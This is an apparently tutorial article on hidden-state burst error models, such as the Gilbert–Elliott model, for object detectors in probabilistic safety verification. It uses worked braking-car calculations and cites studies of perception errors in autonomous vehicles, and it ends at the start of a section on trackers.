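# Hidden-state burst error models for learned perception in probabilistic verification

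## A learned detector inside a control loop, and how its safety is computed

Hidden-state burst error models are statistical models of detectors whose mistakes come in runs. A detector whose camera faces a low sun may miss a pedestrian for two seconds and then detect her in every frame for the next minute. The models treat the cause of such a run, such as glare, fog or a parked van in the way, as a state that is not observed directly but determines the detector's current error rate. Engineers fit these models to recorded detector output and use them in probabilistic verification, which computes how likely the whole system, including the detector, is to reach a dangerous state. The established method of computing this probability makes the simpler assumption that the error in each frame is independent of the errors in other frames.

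### The closed loop

A car that brakes for pedestrians on its own has four parts that matter here. The plant is the physical system under control, in this case the car on its road with the pedestrian ahead. The camera produces an image of the scene. A neural detector, a network trained on labelled images, turns the image into a short report: pedestrian or no pedestrian. The controller turns the report into a command to the brakes, the command changes the car's speed, and the next image comes from a scene that the last command helped to shape. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, write such a loop as four equations:

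camera: y = g(x, v);  detector: z = h(y);  controller: u = c(z);  plant: next x = f(x, u)

Here x is the true state of the plant (for example, distance and speed), y is the image, z is the detector's output (0 or 1), u is the command, and v is the sensing noise.

Because of the feedback, per-frame accuracy alone does not determine safety. A miss, a frame in which the detector fails to report an object that is there, matters little at walking pace but a good deal at high speed, because the car travels farther before the next image. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) computed the probability that a model car stops in the right place beside a pedestrian. For a given top speed, this probability almost always fell as the initial speed rose.

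Engineers can write down f from physics and c from the controller's code, but g and h are harder to model. Perception networks have millions or billions of parameters, and tools that verify a network directly can handle only networks of modest size, as Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. A realistic camera in changing weather is hard to describe with equations. Correct perception is also hard to specify. "Stop before the crosswalk" is easy to express in logic, but nobody can list the arrangements of pixels that make up a pedestrian.

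One way around this is a contract, an accuracy requirement on the detector that implies the safety of the rest of the system. But a contract gives no safety figure if the detector violates it. We focus on an alternative that replaces the camera and network in the model with a probabilistic error model, a table of how often each true state leads to each report from the detector. The table's size does not depend on the size of the network, but the table is the only information about the detector that goes into the final safety figure.

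### What a probabilistic model checker computes

Representing the detector by probabilities makes the whole loop a Markov model. A discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC) consists of a finite set of states, an initial state and, for each state, a fixed probability distribution over the next state. This distribution depends only on the current state, so the state must include any history that affects later behaviour.

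A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choices to a DTMC: each state offers one or more actions, and each action has its own distribution over next states. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines a DTMC as an MDP with one choice per state. Choices can model events whose probabilities are unknown, such as whether a pedestrian will wait or step out. A policy is a rule that determines every choice, and safety is usually assessed under the worst policy.

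A bounded safety property puts a time limit on the bad event, as in "collision within 100 frames". In the model checker PRISM, the query for its probability is `P=? [ F<=100 "collision" ]`, where `F` stands for "finally" and the label "collision" marks the unsafe states. For an MDP, `Pmax=?` gives the highest probability over all policies. The result is the closed-loop failure probability.

For a DTMC, we make the collision state absorbing, so that a chain which enters it never leaves, and raise the transition matrix to the power 100. The entry in the row of the initial state and the column of the collision state is the probability of a collision within 100 steps.

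The programs PRISM and Storm do this for models far too large to write out by hand. The user supplies a compact description, and the program expands it into states and solves the resulting model. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the method to 1980s work on randomised programs and list later uses in airbags, pacemakers and satellites. One analysis of Bluetooth built DTMCs with more than ten billion states. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also name components that use machine learning as a current challenge for verification.

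Checking a property without a time limit requires solving a system of equations, which Storm does to a default precision of 10⁻⁶. When Volk and colleagues loosened that setting to 0.1 on a board-game example, the computed chance of winning fell from 0.631 to 0.582. A time-bounded property of a DTMC avoids this problem because it needs only a fixed number of multiplications, which helps when the failure probability is far below one in a million. The computed probability is this precise for a real car only if the table of detector errors is right.

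### The confusion-matrix abstraction

The usual table is a confusion matrix, a count over a labelled test set of how often objects of each true class received each label. Earlier studies of robots with faulty perception had taken the sensor's error probabilities as known. Badithela and colleagues derived them from the matrix. Their construction fixes the true scene, say a pedestrian on the sidewalk, and goes through every state of the car. For each label that the detector might output, it looks up the state to which the controller would take the car, and adds the label's probability to that transition. In the notation above, with α(s, z) for the probability of output z in state s,

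P(s, s′) = sum of α(s, z) over all outputs z for which f(s, c(z)) = s′

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the idea to an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it points. The aircraft pointed straight ahead in 7,035 of the 11,108 test images. For those images, the network output "straight" 4,748 times, a turn to one side 2,139 times and a turn to the other 148 times. The DTMC uses these proportions (0.675, 0.304 and 0.021) as the probabilities of each reported heading whenever the model aircraft points straight ahead. PRISM checked a version of the model over 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

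A toy chain shows the whole calculation. A delivery robot follows a person and is in one of three states: safe gap, short gap or contact. If the detector reports the person in a frame, the robot returns to the safe gap, and if it misses the person, the robot moves one step closer. The detector misses the person in 10% of frames.

| From \ to | Safe gap | Short gap | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe gap | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
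| Short gap | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Contact | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From the safe gap, contact within two frames requires two misses and has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The probability of contact within three frames is 0.019, because a report followed by two misses adds 0.9 × 0.01. Within 100 frames, the probability reaches 0.60.

Now suppose the detector misses only 5% of frames at the short gap, so that the model has one confusion matrix per plant state. The second row becomes 0.95, 0, 0.05, and the probability of contact within 100 frames drops to 0.36.

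Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2022), in *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems*, introduced this refinement for object detectors, using a separate matrix for each distance band. They tested the off-the-shelf detector YOLOv3 on street scenes from the nuScenes dataset. The modelled car met its requirements with a probability of only around 20%. At low speeds, the probability computed from the distance-based matrices was roughly double that from a single pooled matrix.

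The effect of distance on missed detections depends on the object. Badithela's thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* gives counts for PointPillars, a detector that works on laser scans. PointPillars missed 10% of vehicles and other obstacles within 10 metres and 38% of those at 41 to 50 metres. It missed between 33% and 35% of pedestrians in every distance band out to 40 metres.

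All these matrices are estimated from finite test sets. Cleaveland and colleagues argue that an unsafe system may pass verification if these estimates are treated as exact, so they replace each probability with an interval.

### Dependence on the plant and dependence on the past

Using a separate matrix for each distance makes the error rate depend on the state of the plant. Given the distance, however, a miss in one frame does not change the probability of a miss in the next, so this is still an independent error model. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly state the underlying assumption that the test images are independent samples from a distribution that stays fixed over time.

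A detector's errors can have memory without depending on the state of the plant. For example, a detector might miss 5% of frames after a detection and 60% after a miss, whatever the distance to the object. A model can include memory, dependence on the plant, both or neither, and the two are easy to confuse in a raw log of detector output. A distant object stays distant for many frames, so its misses cluster in the log even if they are independent given the distance. Showing that a detector has memory therefore requires comparing, at the same distance, frames that follow a miss with frames that follow a detection.

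Lighting persists across frames, so it makes perception errors correlated over time. Watson and colleagues report that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. A model with one confusion matrix pooled over both conditions has an accuracy between these figures and draws from the matrix independently at every step, as if the lighting could change from one frame to the next. Watson and colleagues instead use a separate matrix for each lighting condition and keep it for a set number of steps, with independent draws within that period. Burst error models treat the condition as hidden and let it change at random.

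The taxiing study shows how much a safety result can depend on assuming independence. Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a guard that rejects suspicious images, requests a new image after each rejection, and aborts after a set number of rejections in a row (ten in their code). The guard rejected 17.9% of the test images. If rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, and the researchers took the very small probability of aborting as a sign that the fail-safe works. But an aircraft facing a low sun will take ten nearly identical pictures, so if the guard rejects the first, it will probably reject the rest.

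Assuming that detector errors are independent across frames can also make a system look worse than it is. In one example from Badithela and colleagues, the fast car stops correctly only if the detector outputs "pedestrian" or "object" in nine consecutive frames and then "pedestrian" in the tenth. With their matrix, the probability is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or 0.0895 (printed as 0.895 in the paper, with the decimal point misplaced). If the detector kept its first label throughout, the car would stop correctly with probability 10/15, or 0.67. The independence assumption therefore tends to overstate the danger when success requires many good frames in a row, although it tends to understate the danger when failure requires many bad ones.

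Tracking software carries a detected object forward from frame to frame, so it can compensate for an isolated miss. Badithela's chapter leaves tracking out and gives that as one reason its safety figures are so low. A tracker presumably helps much less when misses last for seconds.

### The braking car

We use one invented example from here on. A car travels at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. The camera delivers ten frames a second, so the car moves 1.4 metres between frames. Full braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second and stops it in 14 metres. The pedestrian comes into view at 27 metres. The controller brakes when the detector first reports a pedestrian and keeps braking, whatever the detector outputs afterwards.

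The car can still just stop in the tenth frame, when the pedestrian is 14.4 metres away, but not in the eleventh, when she is 13 metres away. It therefore hits her exactly when the detector misses her in all of the first ten frames. An unbroken sequence of misses of the same object is called a miss run, so a collision requires a miss run of ten. In the DTMC, each miss moves the car to the next in a row of approach states, a report at any point sends it to a safe braking state, and the tenth miss leads to collision. The encounter ends well within 100 frames.

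If errors are independent and the detector misses a share m of frames, the failure probability is m¹⁰. For m = 0.34, close to the pedestrian figure for PointPillars, that is 2 in 100,000. For m = 0.1, it is 1 in 10 billion. A detector that misses one pedestrian in ten for the entire approach and never misses the other nine also misses 10% of frames. It has the same confusion matrix as the independent detector with m = 0.1, but its failure probability is 1 in 10, which is a billion times higher.

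## The Gilbert–Elliott model: two hidden conditions, two error rates

Most real detectors fall between the extremes of independent misses and misses that last for the entire approach. The simplest model of this behavior has two hidden conditions, each with its own error rate, and comes from telephone engineering in the early 1960s.

### Errors on telephone lines

Around 1960, the Bell System was measuring how well its telephone circuits carried binary data. In the standard model of a noisy line, the symmetric binary channel, every digit had the same probability of error, independent of the others. But Gilbert (1960) pointed out in *Capacity of a Burst-Noise Channel* that radio static and switching equipment produce errors in bursts. He needed a burst model simple enough to let him calculate a bursty line's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry data reliably.

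Gilbert's model is a Markov chain with a good state and a bad state. In the good state, every digit arrives intact. In the bad state, each digit is independently wrong with a fixed probability, because real bursts contain correct digits among the errors. The chain may switch states after each digit, but the switching probabilities are small, so both states tend to last.

Gilbert fitted the model to two of the noisiest circuits in the measurements. For a circuit more than 500 miles long, he estimated that the bad state lasted 29 digits on average and corrupted 16% of the digits sent during it. The other circuit carried a local call, and a model with independent errors described it well.

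Elliott (1963, *Estimates of Error Rates for Codes on Burst-Noise Channels*) wanted to predict how often an error-detecting code would miss a corrupted block of digits, which depends on how many errors fall into the block. He allowed errors in the good state too, at a separate rate, and gave a recursion for the probability of m errors in n digits. He also had records from 1,010 test calls. On one long-distance call, about 0.2% of digits were wrong, yet a block of 31 digits was about 35 times as likely to contain exactly 17 errors as exactly one.

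For telephone data, bursts are better than scattered errors. Gilbert showed that a bursty line has a higher capacity than a memoryless line with the same error rate, and Elliott calculated that scattered errors would spoil more blocks and force more retransmissions. For the braking car, bursts are worse, because only a long burst of misses leads to a collision.

### Four parameters and their averages

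To apply the model to a detector, read "frame" for digit, "miss" for error, and "clear" and "degraded" for the good and bad states. The Gilbert–Elliott model then has four parameters:

| Parameter | Meaning | Braking car |
|---|---|---|
| p | probability that a degraded frame follows a clear one | 0.01 |
| r | probability that a clear frame follows a degraded one | 0.09 |
| e_G | miss rate in the clear condition | 0.02 |
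| e_B | miss rate in the degraded condition | 0.8 |

The hidden condition follows its own Markov chain, which the misses do not affect. Given the condition in every frame, the misses are independent. (Readers of the original should note that Gilbert wrote P for the p used here, p for r, and h for 1 − e_B.)

Over a long log, the chain enters the degraded condition as often as it leaves it. If π_B is the share of degraded frames, this means (1 − π_B)p = π_B r, and therefore

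π_B = p/(p + r) = 0.01/0.10 = 0.1

The average miss rate weights the two error rates by these shares:

m = (1 − π_B)e_G + π_B e_B = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.098

A degraded period lasts exactly k frames with probability (1 − r)^(k−1) r. This is a geometric distribution with mean 1/r = 11.1 frames, or 1.1 seconds at ten frames a second. Clear periods last 1/p = 100 frames on average. Gilbert admitted that his only reason for giving degraded periods a geometric length was mathematical simplicity, and semi-Markov models drop this assumption.

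The parameter p is easy to mistake for the error rate. Bouazizi (2026), in *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*, found this mistake in software that simulates poor mobile connections. The simulated link was supposed to lose 1% of packets, but the software used that 1% as p. It set r to 35% and lost every packet in the bad state and none in the good state, so the average loss rate was 0.01/0.36, or 2.78%.

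### How fast the correlation fades

Suppose that the condition is degraded now, and let d_k be the probability that it is degraded k frames later. One more frame changes this probability to

d_(k+1) = (1 − r)d_k + p(1 − d_k) = p + (1 − p − r)d_k

Subtracting π_B from both sides gives

d_(k+1) − π_B = (1 − p − r)(d_k − π_B)

Each frame thus multiplies the distance from the long-run share by 1 − p − r. For the braking car this factor is 0.9, so the distance halves about every 6.6 frames.

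Correlation between misses fades at the same rate. LNTwww's *Burst Error Channels*, a teaching text from the Technical University of Munich, gives the probability that two frames, k frames apart, are both misses:

P(both miss) = m² + (e_B − m)(m − e_G)(1 − p − r)^k

The first term is the value for independent errors. For the braking car, the second term is 0.0548 × 0.9^k. Dividing it by the variance of a single frame's outcome, m(1 − m) = 0.0884, gives the correlation, 0.62 × 0.9^k. The correlation is 0.56 for neighbouring frames and 0.22 for frames ten apart.

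Long degraded periods produce bursts only if the two error rates also differ substantially. *METTLE* (Yu, Yang et al., 2026) lists parameters that earlier researchers had fitted to packet losses on real networks. On an internet telephone call, the bad state lasted five packets on average, and every packet sent during it was lost. For video over a WiMAX wireless link, the bad state lasted 20 packets, but the loss rates were 2% in the bad state and 1% in the good one. In the video case, the correlation between losses of neighbouring packets is below 0.002, so a model that treats losses as independent would do nearly as well.

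### Simpler and more general models

For some parameter values, the model reduces to a simpler one with independent errors. This happens if e_G = e_B, because the condition then has no effect on the error rate. It also happens if p + r = 1, because each frame's condition then doesn't depend on the previous frame's.

If e_G = 0 and e_B = 1, every clear frame is a detection and every degraded frame is a miss. Each frame's condition can then be read from its outcome, so the model reduces to the observed Markov model, in which the chance of a miss depends only on whether the previous frame was a miss.

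Gilbert's original model sets e_G = 0 and leaves e_B free. A miss can then occur only in the degraded condition, while a detection can occur in either. Each miss therefore restarts the process from the same known state, so the gaps between successive misses are independent, as McCullough (1968) noted in *The Binary Regenerative Channel*. Elliott's extension allows misses in the clear condition too, so a miss no longer identifies the condition, and the lengths of successive gaps become dependent.

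| Model | Restriction | Free parameters | What the chance of the next miss depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | e_G = e_B | 1 | nothing in the past |
| Observed Markov | e_G = 0, e_B = 1 | 2 | the previous frame |
| Gilbert | e_G = 0 | 3 | the number of frames since the last miss |
| Gilbert–Elliott | none | 4 | the entire past |

The Markov-modulated Bernoulli process is another name for the Gilbert–Elliott model. A Bernoulli process is a series of independent coin tosses, and "Markov-modulated" means that a Markov chain sets the coin's bias. A hidden Markov model (HMM) generalizes this model to any number of hidden conditions and any kind of output, such as "correct class", "wrong class" and "no report". With g conditions and only misses and detections as outputs, an HMM has g² free parameters, so adding a third condition raises the number from four to nine.

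Authors use the name "Gilbert–Elliott" loosely. *Layered Constructions for Low-Delay Streaming Codes* (2013) applies it to a model in which the bad state loses every packet. Krishnamachari and Gutierrez (2026), in *From Gaussian Fading to Gilbert-Elliott*, use it for the observed Markov model. A published "Gilbert–Elliott fit" may therefore have no hidden condition. Readers can check this by seeing whether both error rates were free parameters.

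### Ten misses in a row

A collision requires misses in all of the first ten frames. We assume that when the pedestrian comes into view, each hidden condition is as likely as it is over the long run, so 10% of encounters begin in the degraded condition.

With independent errors, the probability of ten misses is 0.098¹⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻¹¹.

For a fair comparison, the observed Markov model should have the same miss rate and the same proportion of neighbouring frames that are both misses. The formula for pairs, with k = 1, gives

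P(two misses) = 0.0096 + 0.0548 × 0.9 = 0.0589

The chance of a miss after a miss is therefore 0.0589/0.098 = 0.601. (After a detection it is 0.043.) Ten misses require one initial miss and nine further ones:

0.098 × 0.601⁹ = 0.0010

The hidden model requires keeping track of the condition as well as the misses. A matrix M does both at once. Each entry is the probability of moving from one condition to another and then missing the pedestrian there. *Analysis of Coded Selective-Repeat ARQ via Matrix Signal-Flow Graphs* (2018) uses matrices of this kind for packet errors. For the braking car, M is:

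| From \ to | Clear, and a miss | Degraded, and a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | (1 − p)e_G = 0.0198 | p e_B = 0.0080 |
| Degraded | r e_G = 0.0018 | (1 − r)e_B = 0.7280 |

The probability of n misses in a row is then

P(n misses) = π Mⁿ 1

where π is the row of long-run shares (0.9, 0.1) and 1 is a column of ones, which adds up the two conditions at the end. Elliott's recursion gives the same result when the number of errors equals the length of the block.

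The first multiplication by M gives (0.0180, 0.0800), the probabilities that the first frame is a miss in the clear and in the degraded condition. The second works as follows:

clear: 0.0180 × 0.0198 + 0.0800 × 0.0018 = 0.0005

degraded: 0.0180 × 0.0080 + 0.0800 × 0.7280 = 0.0584

Their sum is 0.0589, the same pair probability as before. Eight more multiplications give (0.00001, 0.0046), so the probability of a collision is 0.0046, or about 1 in 220.

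| Misses in a row | Independent | Observed Markov | Hidden (Gilbert–Elliott) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.0096 | 0.0589 | 0.0589 |
| 3 | 0.00094 | 0.0354 | 0.0426 |
| 5 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0128 | 0.0226 |
| 10 | 8.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0010 | 0.0046 |

Nearly all of the 0.0046 collision probability comes from encounters that are degraded from start to finish. The condition is degraded in the first frame with probability 0.1, remains so for nine more frames with probability 0.91⁹ = 0.43, and produces ten misses with probability 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107. The product is 0.00459. The probability that the car hits the pedestrian is 4.6% if the first frame is degraded and about 1 in 77,000 if it is clear.

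The independent model understates the risk by a factor of more than 50 million relative to the hidden model, and the observed Markov model understates it by a factor of 4.6. Accounting for the previous frame therefore removes most of the discrepancy in this example. The rest remains because the observed Markov model gives a 0.601 chance of another miss however many misses have occurred. In the hidden model, this chance rises from 0.601 after one miss to 0.724 after two and levels off at 0.728, because a second miss makes the degraded condition almost certain.

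### Why no fixed number of past frames is enough

In a Markov chain of order k, the next outcome depends only on the last k outcomes. The observed Markov model has order one. In general, no Markov chain of finite order can reproduce the hidden model exactly.

Let b be the probability, given all outcomes so far, that the coming frame is degraded. The chance of a miss in that frame is e_G + (e_B − e_G)b. Once the outcome is known, Bayes' rule updates b:

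after a miss: b* = e_B b / [e_B b + e_G(1 − b)]

after a detection: b* = (1 − e_B)b / [(1 − e_B)b + (1 − e_G)(1 − b)]

The condition may then change before the next frame, so the new value of b is p + (1 − p − r)b*.

In the Gilbert–Elliott model, the chance of a miss depends on more than the last frame. After miss, miss, detection, the chance that the next frame is a miss is 0.49, but after detection, miss, detection, it is 0.15. Two misses in a row are strong evidence of a degraded condition, and one detection does not cancel that evidence, whereas a lone miss may well have occurred in the clear condition. The observed Markov model gives 0.043 in both cases because it uses only the last frame, which was a detection.

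The same thing happens with longer histories. If the two error rates differ and lie strictly between 0 and 1, and p + r is less than 1, a higher b before an outcome always leads to a higher b after it. So if two histories lead to different values of b, the values still differ after any number of further identical outcomes, although the difference shrinks with every frame. In Gilbert's special case, a miss erases the difference, but a run of detections does not, however long it is, so his model has no finite order either.

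A chain of high enough order can still be a good approximation, because the influence of old frames fades. But it needs a separate miss probability for every possible history, which means 1,024 probabilities for ten frames, compared with four parameters for the hidden model.

### Miss runs are shorter than degraded periods

In the braking-car example, degraded periods last 11.1 frames on average, but miss runs average only 2.5. The detector still detects the pedestrian in one degraded frame out of five, and each detection ends a miss run. Isolated misses in the clear condition lower the average further. An average cycle of one clear and one degraded period has 111 frames and about 11 misses, two in the clear period and nine in the degraded one. These misses form about 4.3 runs.

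The mean length of a miss run does not reveal whether there is a hidden condition. It equals the miss rate divided by the probability that a detection and then a miss occur in two given neighbouring frames. Any two models with the same miss rate and pair statistics therefore have the same mean. The distributions around it can differ a good deal:

| | Observed Markov | Hidden (Gilbert–Elliott) |
|---|---|---|
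| Mean miss run | 2.5 frames | 2.5 frames |
| Runs of a single miss | 40% | 58% |
| Runs of ten or more misses | 1.0% | 3.2% |

Krishnamachari and Gutierrez describe a similar problem for radio links. They model signal strength as varying continuously and count a transmission as failed when the strength is below a threshold. They then derive the observed Markov model that exactly matches the probabilities of switching between success and failure from one time slot to the next. But the model only approximates the lengths of runs of successes and failures, because the signal is probably still close to the threshold just after a switch, and the most recent outcome alone doesn't show whether a switch has just occurred.

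Using the length of miss runs as the length of degraded periods can seriously distort a safety figure. Suppose an engineer measures a mean miss run of 2.5 frames and sets r to 1/2.5 = 0.4 instead of 0.09, while adjusting p to keep 10% of frames degraded. The average miss rate is still 0.098, but the probability of ten misses drops from 0.0046 to 0.00011, about 40 times too low. The correct r is hard to read from a log of misses and detections. Gilbert illustrated this with a simulated sample of 500 digits, in which the chain was in the bad state during parts of some long error-free stretches, but this couldn't be identified from the digits. Estimating r therefore requires a statistical method that accounts for every possible sequence of hidden conditions.

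## What changes when the model moves from radio channels to object detectors

Radio engineers use the Gilbert–Elliott model to describe fading, the rise and fall of a signal's strength. Applying it to a camera relies on three inexact correspondences.

| On a channel | In a detector | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| A digit or packet | A frame | Neighbouring images are nearly the same |
| Fading or line noise | Glare, fog or an obstruction | The condition depends on the scene and on the car's own motion |
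| A wrong digit or lost packet | A miss | Nothing signals a miss, and detectors make other errors too |

Long outages matter for object detectors too. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) used a two-state Markov chain to hide the vehicle ahead from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. Collisions became rarer as the share of time with detections rose to about 75%, but not beyond that. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect, and with short gaps the car could avoid a collision even when it detected the other vehicle only a small part of the time.

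### Frames are not fresh trials

The Gilbert–Elliott model assumes that errors are independent given the hidden state. That is reasonable for transmitted digits if the noise on the line is independent from one digit to the next. But two images taken a tenth of a second apart show the same pedestrian in the same coat against the same wall, so a network that misses her in one will probably miss her in the other, even in good light.

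For this reason, an error rate measured at one frame rate should not be reused at another. Suppose the braking car's camera takes 20 frames a second instead of ten, and degraded periods still last 1.1 seconds on average (so r = 0.045 and p = 0.005). The car now has 19 frames to detect the pedestrian in time. If the miss rates stay the same, the computed collision probability falls from 0.0046 to 0.0006, but most of this improvement is probably an artefact, because the extra images are near-copies of the others.

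### A missed pedestrian looks like an empty road

A receiver can usually detect when a packet is missing. In the model analysed in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Kar, Sinopoli and Moura, 2009), an estimator receives a flag at every step showing whether the measurement arrived. If no measurement arrived, the estimator carries its last estimate forward and increases its computed uncertainty. A controller can respond to that uncertainty, for example by slowing down. Much of the control theory of packet loss assumes such a flag.

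Object detection is closer to the problem in *Optimal recursive estimation with uncertain observation* (Nahi, 1969), where measurements may contain only noise and the estimator is given how often this happens but not when. The braking car's detector outputs 0 both when the road is empty and when it misses a pedestrian. If it never makes false positives, an empty road provides no evidence about the hidden condition, because the output is 0 whether or not the detector is degraded. The probability b that the next frame is degraded therefore stays at its long-run value of 0.1 until a pedestrian appears.

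Assuming independent errors makes a run of blank frames look far more reassuring than it is. On an empty road, the detector always produces five blank frames in a row. With a pedestrian present, the probability of five in a row is 0.0226 under the hidden-state model, so seeing them cuts the odds that someone is there by a factor of 44. Under the independent model, seeing them cuts the odds by a factor of 110,000.

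The US road-safety regulator has opened an engineering analysis of whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software detects when poor visibility has degraded its performance, and whether it alerts the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). The regulator identified nine crashes in its memo, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

Some designs can warn of some missed detections. *Failing to Learn* (2017) flagged suspected detector errors in video-game street scenes when the detector disagreed with a tracker or when its results differed between the two images of a stereo camera. For one detector, the tracker cue flagged 13,205 errors and the stereo cue 8,572, with only 2,637 in common. But a tracker cue needs an earlier detection to start the track, so it would not help the braking car, which crashes only if it never detects the pedestrian in time.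 Another approach is to not assume that space is free when the detector reports nothing. The robot controller in *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) takes this approach and continues to apply its other limits on where the robot may go.

### The scene and the car's speed affect the errors

In a typical channel model, traffic has no effect on the channel. In *Survival-Time Risk Beyond Low-Order Channel Models* (2026), for example, the channel keeps changing in time slots when nobody transmits. A detector's error rate, however, depends on what is in front of it. Piazzoni and colleagues' 2020 paper lists distance, sensor coverage, and the object's size, colour and material. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) argues that the spread of perception errors often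 depends more on the system's state than on time.

The controller changes that state, so it can also change how long an outage lasts. At 7 metres per second, half the original speed, the car can brake to a stop in 3.5 metres and has 34 frames in which to detect the pedestrian. If degraded periods last a fixed average time, like glare from a passing cloud's edge, p and r stay the same and the collision probability is about 2 in a million. If they cover a fixed average distance, like a row of parked vans, the car takes twice as many frames to pass through them, so p and r are both halved and the probability is about 11 in a million. These two cases look the same in a log recorded entirely at 14 metres per second. Input-driven HMMs address this by letting p and r depend on measured quantities.

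### Detectors make other errors besides misses

Gilbert's channel has only one kind of error, a flipped digit. A detector can miss an object, report one that is not there (a false positive), assign the wrong class, or give the wrong position, size or speed. How an error is classified depends on how engineers match reports to real objects. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) points out that a large position error can count as both a miss and a false positive.

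Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted error models to Apollo's output on the nuScenes street scenes, matching detections to objects up to 10 metres away. They then simulated a jaywalking pedestrian 500 times with each sensor setup. The car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with only a camera and in none with laser scans. The two setups detected the pedestrian at similar rates, and the researchers attributed the failures to the camera's large position errors. Under a model of misses alone, the two setups would have looked about equally safe.

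The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019) also involved classification and tracking errors. The test car's radar first picked up the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. According to the summary in *Blind Spot*, the software then classified her as a car, a bicycle and "other", and reset its tracking each time, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. Piazzoni and colleagues reproduced this kind of failure in simulations in 2020. Their detector found the simulated pedestrian in every frame, but the tracker sometimes treated the pedestrian as a new object. As the probability of this approached one half, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake.

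An HMM can represent several kinds of error with one hidden condition or with several. If fog causes both misses and position errors, one condition can set both rates. If wet asphalt causes false positives and low sun causes misses, each cause needs its own condition, and modeling each condition as a two-state chain gives four joint states.

In the braking car, a false positive triggers the brakes, so it can prevent a collision, but it also causes needless stops elsewhere. The collision probability therefore depends on how the model distributes false positives between clear and degraded frames. If they occur in 5% of degraded frames and never in clear ones, the probability falls from 0.0046 to 0.0028. If the same number are spread evenly over all frames, it falls only to 0.0044.

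### One condition can affect several objects and sensors

Adding a second camera seems an obvious remedy for misses. Suppose that each camera has the parameters of the running example and that a report from either one triggers the brakes. The benefit depends on what the cameras have in common:

| Shared by the two cameras | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00002 |
| The hidden condition, but not the individual misses | 0.0005 |
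| The hidden condition and every miss | 0.0046 |

The first row is the square of the single-camera figure. In the second, both cameras are degraded together and each frame gives two independent chances of detection, so the miss rate in degraded frames is 0.8² = 0.64. The risk is about 23 times higher than in the first row. The last row describes two cameras side by side behind the same parked van. The same figures apply to one camera and two pedestrians if detecting either pedestrian is enough to make the car brake.

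*CoPEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2022) simulates a car that receives data from 20 outside perception units, such as roadside sensors. It combines the units' position errors by multiplying the error distributions. This treats the errors as independent, so every added unit makes the combined estimate more precise. Sensors at different viewpoints overcome an obstruction that blocks only one line of sight, but the formula has no term for errors the sensors share, such as those fog can cause.

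Their 2023 model has a similar gap. It gives each object its own detection chain, chosen by the object's position and how much of it is visible. A truck can therefore hide a pedestrian in the model, but the simulated detector misses two equally visible pedestrians in fog independently of each other. The 2020 paper proposed a separate component for light and fog that would apply to every object in the scene. A reasonable design uses one hidden weather condition shared by all objects and a local one for each obstruction. It also accounts for which sensors each condition affects, since glare that blinds a camera does not affect radar.

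### What the hidden condition stands for

On one reading, "degraded" refers to a physical cause, such as fog or low sun, that exists whether or not a detector is running and persists for physical reasons. If the hidden condition is fog, engineers can estimate its frequency from weather records and its effect on the detector from a test track. They can also adapt the model to a foggier town without a new driving log. If fog arrives three times as often and lasts as long as before, p rises from 0.01 to 0.03, the degraded share rises from 10% to 25%, and the collision probability rises to 0.0116.

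On the other reading, the condition is a statistical device that reproduces the correlations between misses. This reading is better supported for most fitted models, because their training data contain only misses and detections, and a good fit to those data does not identify a cause. *Survival-Time Risk Beyond Low-Order Channel Models* describes classes of channels that have the same loss rate and mean burst length but differ in their longer patterns. A detector's "degraded" state usually combines glare, rain, parked vans and unusual clothing, and its parameters are averages over that mixture. A new road changes the mixture, which can change r and e_B as well as p.

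The safer default is therefore to treat the condition as statistical and to collect a new log for new weather or a new road. Changing p alone is justified only if the inferred degraded periods match an independent record of a physical cause, such as readings from a visibility sensor, and the detector's error rates under that cause are stable from place to place. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) uses a method that works whether or not the condition corresponds to a physical cause. It treats the environment as an unknown probability distribution, computes a safety guarantee from sample runs, and checks whether the guarantee holds where the system is deployed.

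### Trackers and confirmation rules

In most vehicles, a tracker processes the detector's output before the controller uses it to brake. The tracker can change the error process in two opposite ways. It fills gaps after an object has been detected, but it may delay the first report until detections agree across enough frames.

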